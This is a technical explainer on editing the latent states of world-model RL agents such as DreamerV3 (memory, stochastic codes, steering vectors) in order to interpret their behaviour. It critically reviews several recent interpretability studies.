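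In medicine or economics this choice is a serious problem, because no one can observe the random draws behind a patient's outcome. *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020) stresses that reliable counterfactual conclusions there require an additional assumption, such as counterfactual stability. In a world model, the researcher controls the sampler. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, point out that when a model generates its own rollout, the program can store the noise instead of inferring it afterwards. They demonstrated coupling in a small grid world by changing the agent's actions partway through a rollout. The parts of the picture that the change could not have reached stayed almost identical when the noise was shared, but differed randomly when it was not.

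Ma and colleagues index the stored noise by time step. This avoids a common error in which the edited run draws one extra random number when it resamples the code, so that every later draw shifts by one place and the runs are no longer coupled. In the acting loop, the actor's action sampling and the environment also need shared random draws. The Atari benchmark, for instance, randomly repeats some of the agent's actions. A simple check is to run the agent twice without an edit and confirm that the two runs are identical.

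### Information in the logits may not reach the actor

Whether to edit the logits or the sample also depends on where the relevant information is. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether the current values of two task variables could be read from each of six quantities inside DreamerV3. The test covered four checkpoints, with 2,048 starting states for each, and a quantity passed only if the readout was accurate enough for both variables. The checkpoints differ in what Vakalis calls the query-loss scale, apparently the weight of an extra training loss on those variables.

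| Quantity | Scale 1 | Scale 4 | Scale 16 | Scale 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior logits, centered | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Posterior probabilities | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Sampled code $z$ | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Most probable code (mode) | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Memory $h$ | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| $h$ and sampled $z$ together | fail | fail | fail | fail |

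Centering normally means subtracting the average logit of each variable. This removes an offset that has no effect on the probabilities.

In a follow-up with four other training runs, Vakalis replaced the exact logits with estimates from repeated samples. The exact logits passed in all four runs. The estimates improved steadily with more samples, but even with 1,024 samples they did not pass for both variables in every run.

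The likely explanation is that logits preserve differences between options that the model almost never samples. If an option's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, its log-probability falls by 2.3, a change that a linear readout can easily use. The probability falls by only 0.0009. In 1,024 samples, the option would appear about once before the change and probably not at all after it.

The last row of the table matters most here because the standard actor receives exactly $h$ and one sampled $z$. A researcher may find the ball's position in the logits and edit it there, but leave the actor's input unchanged because no variable switches to another option. With coupled noise, this is easy to detect by counting how many of the 32 variables changed. If none did, the action probabilities must be identical and the run doesn't show whether the actor uses the ball's position, so any report of a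 logit edit should include this count.

The result does not show that the actor lacks the information. Vakalis's main readout is linear, while the actor is a three-layer network and may extract more. The paper doesn't name the two task variables in the DreamerV3 test or give the numerical thresholds, so some failures may have been narrow. The actor also receives a new sample at every step. Even if a single code carries little information about the ball, a change in the odds can shift the agent's average behavior over many steps.

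### Refining the state before acting

Earlier work edited the state to improve the agent rather than to explain it. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adjusted DreamerV3's latent state before every action, without changing any network weights. The method rolled out three short imagined futures from the current state, measured how uncertain the model was along them, and took a gradient step on $h_t$ to reduce that uncertainty. It then ran the encoder again with the new $h_t$ and took the most probable code as $z_t$. It repeated this process ten times per action.

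They tried three measures of uncertainty:

- the KL divergence between posterior and prior along the imagined future, with the decoder's own pictures standing in for the missing frames
- the disagreement among several networks trained to predict $z$ from $h$
- the entropy of the prior

A penalty kept the new posterior close to the original. Reducing entropy brought no significant improvement in the task where it was tested. The other two measures had mixed effects on returns. In a task where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, both raised the scores of agents trained for up to 2.5 million steps.

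The most detailed results come from a maze in which Benfeghoul and colleagues could run the refined and ordinary agents from identical starting positions. Over all episodes, the refined agents scored 0.66 and 0.67, against 0.68 for the ordinary agent. In the 17% of episodes where the ordinary agent scored below 0.50, it averaged 0.19, while the refined agents averaged 0.60 and 0.57. Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that the method helps most where the agent would otherwise do badly.

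However, they picked these episodes because the ordinary agent had failed in them. Any disturbance that changed the agent's path would have given it another try, with an expected score near its overall average, and the refined agents scored close to that average. They also often did worse in the episodes where the ordinary agent had done best. A control with random changes to $h_t$ of the same size could separate real improvement from this selection effect, but the paper reports none.

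The method also improved the decoder's reconstructions more consistently than it improved returns, which fits with the decoder and the actor being separate networks. These results provide limited evidence about $z_t$, since the code changed only because the memory did, and the actor received both changes at once.

### Interpreting a change in the action

If editing only $z_t$ shifts the action probabilities at the same step, the actor is sensitive to the current scene code given the memory $h_t$. The same edit might have no effect with a different $h_t$. To interpret the shift as a response to the ball, the researcher also needs evidence that the edited variables describe the ball and not, say, the floor behind it. Changing the same number of variables at random is a useful control.

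The code can contain more than the current frame shows, because the encoder also reads $h_t$. At the locked door, $z_{30}$ might include information about the key that the agent picked up at step 5, even if no key is visible. A shift after an edit to $z_{30}$ could then reflect information that the encoder copied from $h_{30}$.

If overwriting $z_{20}$ does not shift the action, the actor may still use the ball's position. After several steps with the ball in view, $h_{20}$ probably contains the position too, and the overwrite leaves $h_{20}$ unchanged, so the actor may be reading the position from there.

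## Editing the deterministic state

At step 30, the agent stands in front of the locked door. The frame doesn't show the key the agent picked up at step 5, so any record of the key must come from the memory. To test whether the agent uses that record, the researcher edits $h_{30}$, at point B in the diagram.

### Why Dreamer has a separate memory

Hafner and colleagues tested whether PlaNet needed both the deterministic and stochastic parts of its state by comparing the RSSM with a purely deterministic model and a purely stochastic one on six control tasks. Both parts mattered on all six, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. The researchers suggest that this is because the starting state is partly hidden, which makes the tasks look random to the agent, or because the noise makes its plans more cautious.

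The deterministic part helps the agent remember a cart that has to swing up a pole, since the camera is fixed and the cart can leave the picture. A purely stochastic model could in principle remember the cart by setting the variance of some components to zero, but Hafner and colleagues note that training may not find that solution.

Later work suggests that a memory doesn't have to be deterministic. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022) built a purely stochastic model that performed comparably to DreamerV2 on continuous control and much better than PlaNet's stochastic model. Their model has a mechanism for copying old values forward, which they found important for getting it to train. PlaNet's stochastic model may have done worse because it had no reliable way to keep a value. Jain and colleagues' model stores memory and the current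 scene in one vector, so it has no separate $h$ to edit.

### How the memory keeps or overwrites a value

In PlaNet and Dreamer, the function $f$ contains a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. If $i_t$ is the input computed from the previous code and action, a standard GRU computes:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r i_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$u_t = \sigma(W_u i_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u)$$
$$n_t = \tanh\big(W_n i_t + b_n + r_t \odot (U_n h_{t-1} + c_n)\big)$$
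$$h_t = u_t \odot n_t + (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector $n_t$ is a candidate for the new memory. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old memory contributes to the candidate, and the update gate $u_t$ sets how far each coordinate of the memory moves toward the candidate.

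Suppose one coordinate of $h$ is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.6. An update gate of 0.05 gives a new value of 0.73, close to the old one, while a gate of 0.9 gives −0.46. PyTorch's GRU cell documentation uses the opposite convention, in which a gate near 1 keeps the old value. It also calls this gate $z$, which is unrelated to the stochastic state.

Even a small gate value erodes a memory over time. At 0.05 per step, only 28% of the value from step 5 would survive to step 30 by copying. To preserve 90%, the gate would have to stay near 0.004. A trained model can also refresh a value, because the candidate depends on the old memory and can write the same information again. The record of the key at step 30 may therefore be in different coordinates from the record at step 6.

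Jain and colleagues also tried to reduce this erosion in a model that keeps the separate $h$. They made the update gate binary, so that each coordinate is either copied exactly or replaced by its candidate. They tested the model in a game where the agent sees only part of an arena and pushes objects to a goal, which requires remembering objects outside its view. It clearly outperformed DreamerV2 in most versions. In this model, an edited coordinate would keep its exact value until its gate opened.

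The memory in DreamerV3's default 200-million-parameter model has 8,192 coordinates, compared with 200 in PlaNet. Hafner and colleagues divide DreamerV3's GRU into eight blocks to save computation. Each block has its own recurrent weights, but the input to the GRU includes a linear embedding of the whole memory, so an edit in one block can affect all eight at the next step.

### A test for impossible values

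In a standard GRU, every coordinate of $h$ stays between −1 and 1. The tanh function keeps the candidate in this range, and the new value is a weighted average of the candidate and the old value:

$$|h_{t,i}| \le u_{t,i}\,|n_{t,i}| + (1-u_{t,i})\,|h_{t-1,i}| \le 1$$

If the episode starts from a memory within the range, such as all zeros, the memory stays within the range at every step. Setting a coordinate to 1.7 therefore produces a memory that the model could never have computed.

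DreamerV3 probably has the same limits. The paper describes the sequence model as a GRU but doesn't give its gate equations. The block structure makes no difference, because the argument depends only on the tanh and the averaging. However, the paper lists SiLU as the network's general activation function, and a candidate computed with SiLU would have no upper limit. The block GRU in PyTorch's TorchRL library also offers a choice of activation functions. It is worth checking the line of code that computes the candidate, then recording the largest absolute value in $h$ over some ordinary episodes. The Dreamer-style agent in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a standard GRU with tanh, so the limits apply there.

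The researcher has to run the range test when making the edit, because an impossible value can be back in range a few steps later. If $h_i$ is above 1, each update reduces the excess to at most $1-u_i$ times its previous size. Values of exactly 1 should pass, since 16-bit arithmetic can round a number just below 1 up to 1.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an edited memory is realistic, because any mixture of coordinates from two recorded memories passes, including one that represents the agent as being in two rooms at once. A stricter check compares the edited memory with recorded ones, for instance by measuring its distance to the nearest one.

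### Copying a memory from a donor

The most complete edit replaces all of $h_{30}$ with the memory from a donor state. If the agent never picked up a key in the donor episode and walks away from the door after the edit, the missing key may be the reason, but so may anything else the model retained from that episode, such as where the agent had been, how fast it was moving and what it saw in other rooms.

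A maze experiment outside the Dreamer family shows how to control for this. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* studied a convolutional network that navigates toward cheese. The researchers suspected that certain channels mainly encoded the cheese's location, so they replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different random maze. The network behaved roughly as before when the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, but its behavior changed significantly when the coordinates differed.

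The same design would work for the key. One donor has a key and the other doesn't, and both differ from the recipient in other ways. If the agent keeps going to the door with the first donor's memory but not with the second's, the key explains the difference better than the general disruption of swapping memories does. Several donors of each kind are better than one, because a single pair can differ in some other relevant way.

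The full-history edit described earlier provides an even closer donor. Its memory $h'_{30}$ comes from almost the same episode, except that the agent left the key on the floor. Copying $h'_{30}$ into the original run before the encoder runs gives the same state distribution as the full-history edit. The donor edit differs from the full-history edit when the researcher copies only part of $h'_{30}$ or copies it after encoding.

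A donor edit can also fail because the model never stored the fact. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from a model's internal state, to recover the positions of walls and objects in a maze. All the models beat a baseline that used only the current image, but none remembered perfectly, and for the walls of the larger 15 × 15 mazes they barely beat it. If a probe can't distinguish $h_{30}$ with the key from $h_{30}$ without it, an unchanged action after the swap is weak evidence about the actor.

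### Resetting the memory

A reset replaces the memory with its value at the start of an episode. It needs no donor and is a quick way to test whether the memory matters at all in the current situation.

The researcher can reset the memory by setting $h_{30}$ to zero, but the GRU may never output a vector of zeros, even on the first step of an episode. Alternatively, the researcher can reset the inputs to $f$ (the previous memory, code and action) and let the model compute $h_{30}$ as usual. This gives the state the agent would have if the episode had started in front of the door.

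How well the agent handles a reset may depend on the version. Hafner and colleagues list the use of stored latent states in replay as new in DreamerV3, so earlier versions presumably started every training sequence with an empty memory, even mid-episode. Those versions would have been trained far more on continuing an episode from an empty memory, so an odd action from DreamerV3 after a reset may simply be a response to an unfamiliar state.

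A reset also erases too much to show which missing information changed the agent's behavior. The agent loses its memory of the key, the layout of the maze and its own speed, which a single frame can't show. If it then stops in front of the door, the loss of any of these could be responsible.

### Changing selected coordinates

To find which coordinates of the deterministic state affect the actor, the researcher can copy only some of them from the donor state $h'_{30}$ into $h_{30}$. The coordinates with the largest differences $h'_{30} - h_{30}$ are natural candidates. However, a large difference may have little or no effect, because the actor's first layer multiplies it by that coordinate's weights, which may be close to zero. Ranking the coordinates by difference times weight accounts for this.

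The researcher can copy only the selected coordinates and check whether the agent stops going to the door. In a separate test, the researcher copies only the other coordinates. If both edits stop the agent, the information is probably present in more than one place. A random edit of the same size is again a useful control.

Searching one coordinate at a time is reasonable because the update gate acts on each coordinate separately. But as with the variables in $z$, the coordinates that encode the key may also encode something else.

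### Before or after the encoder

Editing $h_{30}$ before encoding also changes the code, while editing it after encoding leaves the code unchanged, so the edited $h_{30}$ is paired with a code computed from the original. The table also includes two variants that are easy to produce by accident.

| What the researcher edits | Code the actor receives | Memory entering the next update |
|---|---|---|
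| Carried memory $h_{29}$, before $f$ runs | New | Edited, after passing through the gates |
| $h_{30}$, before encoding | New | Edited |
| $h_{30}$, after encoding | Original | Edited |
| Only the actor's copy of $h_{30}$ | Original | Original |

The first variant is a likely mistake in TorchRL, where the agent carries its "belief" from one environment step to the next. Changing the belief between steps edits $h_{29}$, and the GRU may overwrite part of the change before it reaches the encoder or actor. To edit $h_{30}$ before encoding, the researcher has to intervene between the module that updates the belief and the one that computes the posterior.

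Comparing the second and third variants shows how much of the effect passes through the code. Write $P(h, z)$ for the probability that the actor heads for the door, with primes for the edited memory and the code computed from it. The total change splits into two parts:

$$P(h',z') - P(h,z) = \big[P(h',z) - P(h,z)\big] + \big[P(h',z') - P(h',z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of editing after encoding, and the second is the additional effect of the new code. For example, if the probability is 0.9 without an edit, 0.6 with the edit after encoding and 0.2 with the edit before it, the memory accounts for a drop of 0.3 and the new code for a further 0.4.

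That division depends on the order of the changes. If the researcher pairs the new code $z'$ with the original memory, the probability might fall only from 0.9 to 0.85. The code's effect would then be 0.05 with the original memory and 0.4 with the edited one, so neither number is the code's own share. Reporting the probability for all four combinations of memory and code avoids having to choose.

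Editing the memory after encoding can also pair it with a code that would almost never occur with it. The researcher can check this by computing the old code's probability under the posterior for the edited memory, $q(z_{30} \mid h'_{30}, x_{30})$. If it is about as high as under the original memory, editing before or after encoding should give similar results. If it is far lower, the actor's response may be due to the mismatch between the memory and the code.

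### When later frames correct a false memory

Suppose the researcher gives the agent a false memory and then lets the episode continue. If the memory concerns a ball in plain view, the next frame can correct it, as it can after an edit to the code. A false memory of the key is harder to correct. An ideal observer would update its belief by the rule

$$\frac{P(\text{key} \mid x)}{P(\text{no key} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{key})}{P(\text{no key})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{key})}{P(x \mid \text{no key})}$$

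If a frame $x$ is equally likely with and without the key, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many such frames follow. Dreamer is not an ideal observer, so its gates may still erase the false memory without any evidence against it.

Some frames do carry indirect evidence. An agent that falsely remembers leaving the key on the floor might walk back through that room and see that the key is gone. The door also provides evidence, but only if the agent tries it. An agent that falsely remembers having the key will probably try the door and find that it doesn't open. An agent that has the key but falsely remembers not having it may never try the door, and so never get the observation that would correct its memory. The two edits can therefore last for very different lengths of time, even if they change $h_{30}$ by the same amount.

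The edited memory also affects how the encoder interprets later frames. If a frame is ambiguous, such as one showing a dark shape on the floor that could be a key, the false memory may bias the code toward the wrong interpretation, which $f$ then writes back into the memory.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

The most direct study of DreamerV3's memory, the NeurIPS workshop paper *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025), changed the network's weights. It found that the agent relies on sparse memory representations and on small subnetworks, called circuits, to store memories and act on them. In a sparse representation, only a small part of the vector carries the information. If the key is also encoded sparsely, copying a few coordinates of $h$ from a donor could be enough to change the agent's behavior.

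Sobotka extracted the circuits with a differentiable method, which uses gradient descent to find a binary mask that keeps some parameters and removes the rest. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters retained full task performance. In a model with 12 million parameters, that would be about 19,000.

The circuits appeared early in training, and applying them as masks to undertrained models improved those models. This makes the circuits useful but harder to interpret, because if choosing which weights to remove can improve an agent, the search for a mask is itself a kind of training. A small circuit that performs the task has sufficient weights to do so, but the full network may have performed it differently.

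Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behavior by gradient descent, with an average success rate of 90%. The circuit sizes, the improved undertrained models and the 90% rate all concern changes to the model's parameters. The abstract reports no experiment that overwrites $h$ without changing the weights.

Editing the weights changes how the agent stores or uses memories at every step of every episode, whereas overwriting $h_{30}$ changes one memory once. An agent with edited weights might ignore keys even though its memory still records them correctly. The 90% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a donor memory would redirect the agent.

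The closest experiment on the state itself is Benfeghoul and colleagues' refinement method, which corresponds to the second row of the timing table. They designed it to reduce the model's uncertainty, so it did not test any particular memory.

### More than the key

If replacing $h_{30}$ changes the agent's action while the frame stays the same, the action depends on something in the memory. But even the closely matched donor differs from the original in more than the key. In its history, the agent took a different action at step 5 and then saw a key lying on the floor for several frames. The actor might respond to either of these differences, or to a general record of progress in the task. A second pair of histories, in which the agent picks up a useless object in one and leaves it in the other, would help rule out these explanations. If that pair produces the same shift, the agent is probably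 not responding to the key specifically.

An unchanged action is informative only if the memory contained information about the key and the edit removed it. If the researcher edits the memory after encoding, the old $z_{30}$ may still contain information about the key that the actor can use. Editing before encoding prevents this as long as the whole memory comes from the donor. If the researcher copies only some coordinates, the encoder can still recover the key from the rest.

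## Adding a direction to the latent state

A donor memory brings in the key along with everything else about the donor's episode. A researcher with many recorded states can average most of these extras away. Latent arithmetic takes the average of the states that have a feature, subtracts the average of the states that lack it, and adds the difference to the current state:

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} s_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} s_j^{-}, \qquad s' = s + \alpha v$$

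Here $s$ is the part of the state that the researcher edits, such as $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit turns the average state without a key into the average state with one. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the edit, so the same vector can add or remove a key. The edit leaves other information in the current state unchanged, such as the agent's record of the rooms it has visited, provided that $v$ contains none of that information.

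### Finding the direction

The vector $v$ often contains more than the researcher wants. If agents with a key tend to be later in the episode and closer to a door, the difference of means also includes lateness and closeness to doors. The remedy is to choose examples that differ in little besides the key. *VSPO* (2026), which trains language models using such vectors, used a stronger model to rewrite responses toward two opposite ends of a property, then took the difference between the average activations. For Dreamer, the full-history edit can supply similar pairs by replaying the same episode with and without the pickup. Pairing helps because both averages then cover nearly the same rooms and time steps. The formula stays the same, since the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the averages.

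Another candidate is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe, a classifier trained to compute a score $w \cdot s + b$ for whether the agent has the key. A direction that is good for detecting a feature may be bad for changing it. Suppose the first coordinate of the memory is $k + n$, where $k$ is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and $n$ is something unrelated, such as elapsed time. The second coordinate is $n$ alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. But gaining a key changes only the first coordinate, and the difference of means is $(1, 0)$ if $k$ and $n$ are uncorrelated. Adding $w$ instead raises $k$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1.

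A weakness of the difference of means is that it also includes any average difference in $n$ between agents with and without a key. If $n$ is higher by $c$ on average for agents with a key, the difference of means becomes $(1 + c, c)$, while the probe direction stays at $(1, -1)$.

Both methods add the same vector in every situation, whereas a fitted edit can adapt to the current state. The researcher collects pairs of states from before and after a known change, computes the difference within each pair, and fits a function that predicts this difference. One way to keep the function simple is to let it choose only the amounts of a few fixed directions:

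$$s' = s + U\,c(s, e)$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions, $e$ describes the requested change, and $c$ gives the amount of each direction to add. With a single column and a constant $c$, this reduces to latent arithmetic.

### Adding to the memory

Addition suits $h$ because its coordinates are continuous. They take many values between −1 and 1 in ordinary episodes, so a small step along $v$ usually gives an $h$ close to ones the model has produced before. The actor's probabilities also change smoothly with $\alpha$, so the researcher can plot them over a range of $\alpha$ instead of only comparing them before and after a single change.

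Larger steps can push a coordinate past the GRU's limits. Blending the current memory with a donor's, $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha h'$, always stays in range for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Latent arithmetic has no such guarantee, because it adds a difference between two averages to some third state. The largest strength that keeps every coordinate in range is

$$\alpha_{\max} = \min_{i:\,v_i \neq 0} \frac{\mathrm{sign}(v_i) - h_i}{v_i}$$

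With 8,192 coordinates, a few are probably already close to a limit, and one of them is enough to bring $\alpha_{\max}$ near zero. Clipping those coordinates keeps the memory in range but changes the direction of the edit, so researchers should report how many coordinates they clipped.

Adding $v$ at every step is a much stronger edit than adding it once. If a coordinate's update gate stays at 0.05 and its candidate doesn't respond to the edit, 95% of the accumulated addition carries over to the next step. Adding 0.1 per step then builds up toward $0.1/0.05 = 2$, far outside the coordinate's range.

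### Adding to the code

Addition works for the first Dreamer's continuous $z$ much as it does for $h$, but not for categorical variables. Suppose one variable takes option 3 in 80% of the states with the ball on the right and 30% of those with the ball on the left, and otherwise takes option 7. An average of one-hot codes is a list of frequencies, so $v$ has 0.5 at option 3 and −0.5 at option 7. Adding $v$ to a code with option 7 active gives 0.5 at both options, and adding it to a code with option 3 active gives 1.5 at option 3 and −0.5 at option 7.

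Sampling never produces either of these fractional codes. The actor's first layer can still process them, and for the half-and-half code it outputs the midpoint between its outputs for the two options. The later layers never received such midpoints in training, so a change in the action may just be a response to malformed input. Rounding to the nearest one-hot code doesn't help much, because the edit then does nothing until $\alpha$ crosses a threshold.

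One can instead compute a direction $v$ from average logits, add $\alpha v$ to the current logits and sample again, so that the actor still receives a one-hot code. Yao and colleagues added difference-of-means, probe and fitted edits to DreamerV3's prior logits in this way. Most of these edits changed the predicted images only slightly.

Here, a large $\alpha$ can produce a code that is typical of neither group of states. Suppose the most likely option has a logit of 0 in both groups, and another option averages −9 in one group and −6 in the other. The model almost never samples the second option in either group. But its entry in $v$ is 3, so with $\alpha = 4$ its logit rises from −9 to 3, and the model picks it over the formerly dominant option about 95% of the time.

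### A fitted edit in a model of colliding discs

Yang Liu and Yuming Chen tested a fitted edit in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They simulated two discs moving and colliding in a square arena and trained a recurrent network with a 192-dimensional hidden state to predict the motion. The network has GRU memories for each disc and for the whole scene, as well as prior and posterior components like those of an RSSM. It receives the discs' positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers, but only in the first five frames and at the step of the edit.

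Liu and Chen wanted to change one component of one disc's velocity at step 7 and have the model continue as if the disc had been moving that way. To check that the model could do this at all, they first altered the observation at step 7, let the model update its hidden state as usual, and ran it for 12 more steps without observations. This rollout, the re-encoded reference, corresponds to repainting a frame. In newly trained networks, at least 92.2% of cases met the accuracy criteria in every test of the re-encoded and unedited rollouts.

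They then built the edit:

1. They recorded 1,024 differences between re-encoded and original hidden states.
2. They used a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that capture as much of these differences as possible.
3. They fitted a linear map with 12 inputs, the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change, to predict the amount of each direction.
4. For each new case, they added the predicted combination to the hidden state once and ran the model for 12 steps without observations or further edits.

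Unlike a donor edit, this doesn't require the re-encoded state for the new case. Edits with one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed, but Liu and Chen did not try three. The scene also has four velocity components, two per disc, but Liu and Chen don't match directions to components and warn against reading four as the true dimension of the model's state.

To test whether the result would replicate, they kept the procedure fixed and trained three networks with new random seeds, fitting new directions and a new map to each. A case passed if five measures stayed within preset limits. These covered the edited velocity, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the 12 predicted steps, the quantities the edit should not have changed, and consistency with the simulator's physics. To pass, a network had to succeed on at least 80% of the cases in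 each of two groups, one without collisions and one in which the original trajectory included a collision.

| Fresh network | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | fail |

The procedure replicated under the criterion Liu and Chen had set in advance, which was two passes out of three, but three networks are weak evidence of how often it would work in general. Random vectors of the same length failed in all three networks. Edits aimed at the wrong disc also failed to reproduce the requested change, so merely disturbing the hidden state does not explain the success.

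The edit also passed in two of the three networks at each of steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, using the directions and map fitted at step 7.

### When doing nothing passes the test

Liu and Chen then tried to edit position instead of velocity. In three development networks, they shifted one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 along one axis and left the velocities unchanged. The intended edit passed the accuracy test in all three networks at every size, but so did a random vector of the same length and no edit. None of the networks passed the check that an edit aimed at the wrong disc should do worse.

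This is probably because the shifts were too small relative to the error limits. The scoring divides each error by a typical spread of that quantity, which for positions is between 0.56 and 0.69. An unedited run is wrong by the size of the shift, so the largest shift gives an error of at most $0.20/0.56 \approx 0.36$. In the velocity experiments, the limit for the edited quantity was 0.39 without collisions and 0.47 with them. If the position test used the same limits, an unedited run would pass. A missed velocity change also causes a growing position error, up to 0.79 after 12 steps for the largest change, whereas a missed shift stays the same size until something collides.

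The velocity results have a milder version of this problem. The requested changes were 0.066, 0.132 and 0.264, and the typical spreads of the velocities are 0.36 to 0.40, so an otherwise accurate unedited run would stay within the limit on the edited velocity for the two smaller changes and exceed it only for the largest. The right baseline for the pass rates in the table is the pass rate of an unedited run, which may be well above zero.

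### Do the changes add up?

Latent arithmetic assumes that the effects of separate changes add. Liu and Chen checked this by changing both velocity components of one disc. They compared the re-encoded response $d_{xy}$ to the double change with the sum of the responses $d_x$ and $d_y$ to the two single changes, after rescaling the hidden state so that ordinary variation was equal in all directions:

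$$E = \frac{2\,\|d_{xy} - (d_x + d_y)\|}{\|d_{xy}\| + \|d_x + d_y\|}$$

The error is 0 when the changes add perfectly. The median error was 0.86 in networks trained only on ordinary trajectories, 0.62 in networks also trained on single velocity changes, and 0.50 in networks trained on double changes as well. If the two compared vectors are equally long, these errors correspond to angles of about 51, 36 and 29 degrees, so the changes add only roughly. A Dreamer agent trains on ordinary trajectories, the condition with the largest error.

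The fitted edit nevertheless handled double changes well. In the networks trained on single changes, a map fitted without any double changes passed in 90.1% of cases, compared with 97.0% for the re-encoded reference. An edit apparently doesn't need to match the model's own response closely to steer the rollout. In a linear approximation of the dynamics, only 2% to 3% of the edit's squared effect remained in its four directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the other 188 dimensions.

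### What would be different in Dreamer

The discs model has no actor, and every action in these experiments was zero, so the results concern predictions, not behavior. The model also has no random sampling, so a small edit can't be erased when a category is sampled. Half of its training weight was on trajectories with a sudden velocity change at one step, so unlike a typical Dreamer agent, it was trained on the kind of jump that the edit imposes.

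Collecting the paired differences would also take more care, because an altered frame reaches Dreamer's memory only one step later.

The discs model receives velocities as numbers, while Dreamer must infer them from successive images. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained small nonlinear networks to read physical quantities from the latent states of DreamerV3 and two other world models on simple control tasks. For positions, the error was 0% to 7% of a shuffled-label baseline in most conditions. For velocities, it was 3% to 22%, and models trained on images did much worse than models trained on the simulator's state. A velocity direction found in an image-based Dreamer agent may therefore be considerably noisier than one found in the discs model.

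### What a correlation of 0.97 measures

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested probe directions in IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models for Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, gradually removing noise from an image. Linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout explained 85% of its variance in IRIS and 81% in DIAMOND.

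Zhang then added unit-length probe directions, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the hidden states in layer 5 of IRIS on Breakout, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the edit. This KL divergence had a correlation of about 0.97 with $|\alpha|$ for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. The correlations show that larger edits changed the predictions more, but not that the predicted ball moved, or that it moved in the right direction. Taking the absolute value also discards the difference between pushing left and pushing right. Zhang reports no such results for DIAMOND.

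Almost any direction would give a similar number. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's length:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\hat{w}^{\top} F\, \hat{w}$$

The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction in the hidden state. Unless the predictions are completely insensitive to $\hat{w}$, the curve has the same shape regardless of what $\hat{w}$ represents. If the strengths are evenly spaced from zero upward, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is about $\sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$.

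Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the correlations alone can't support that because the study has no random directions for comparison. The effect sizes are more informative. At $\alpha = 40$, the paddle direction produced a KL divergence of 0.033, compared with only 0.002 for the ball directions, so predictions are more sensitive to the paddle direction. A more direct test would decode the predicted frames and check whether a positive $\alpha$ moves the ball to the right and a negative one moves it to the left. Even that would test only the world model's predictions, since the experiment includes no actor.

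### Steering a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence that an added direction can redirect an agent comes from a recurrent agent that is not a Dreamer. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. DRC has no explicit world model and no separate $z$. Each of its three layers keeps a continuous memory with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

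They trained linear probes on the 32 numbers at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". To edit the agent's plan, they added the probe's vector for the desired answer to the memory at that square.

Bush and colleagues designed test levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent moved onto it or pushed the box off it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, each with five trained probes and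 five random ones of similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly did better everywhere, but the random ones did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The random probes also varied a lot: for the agent's path in layer 3, their success rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five probes, at least one must have succeeded in roughly 70% of the levels or more. A researcher who tried a single random vector could easily have picked that one, or one that never worked.

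The intervention succeeded less often when the vectors were too short to change the plan, or so long that they pushed the memory away from its usual values. Editing more squares of the long route raised the success rate when the vectors were short and lowered it when they were long.

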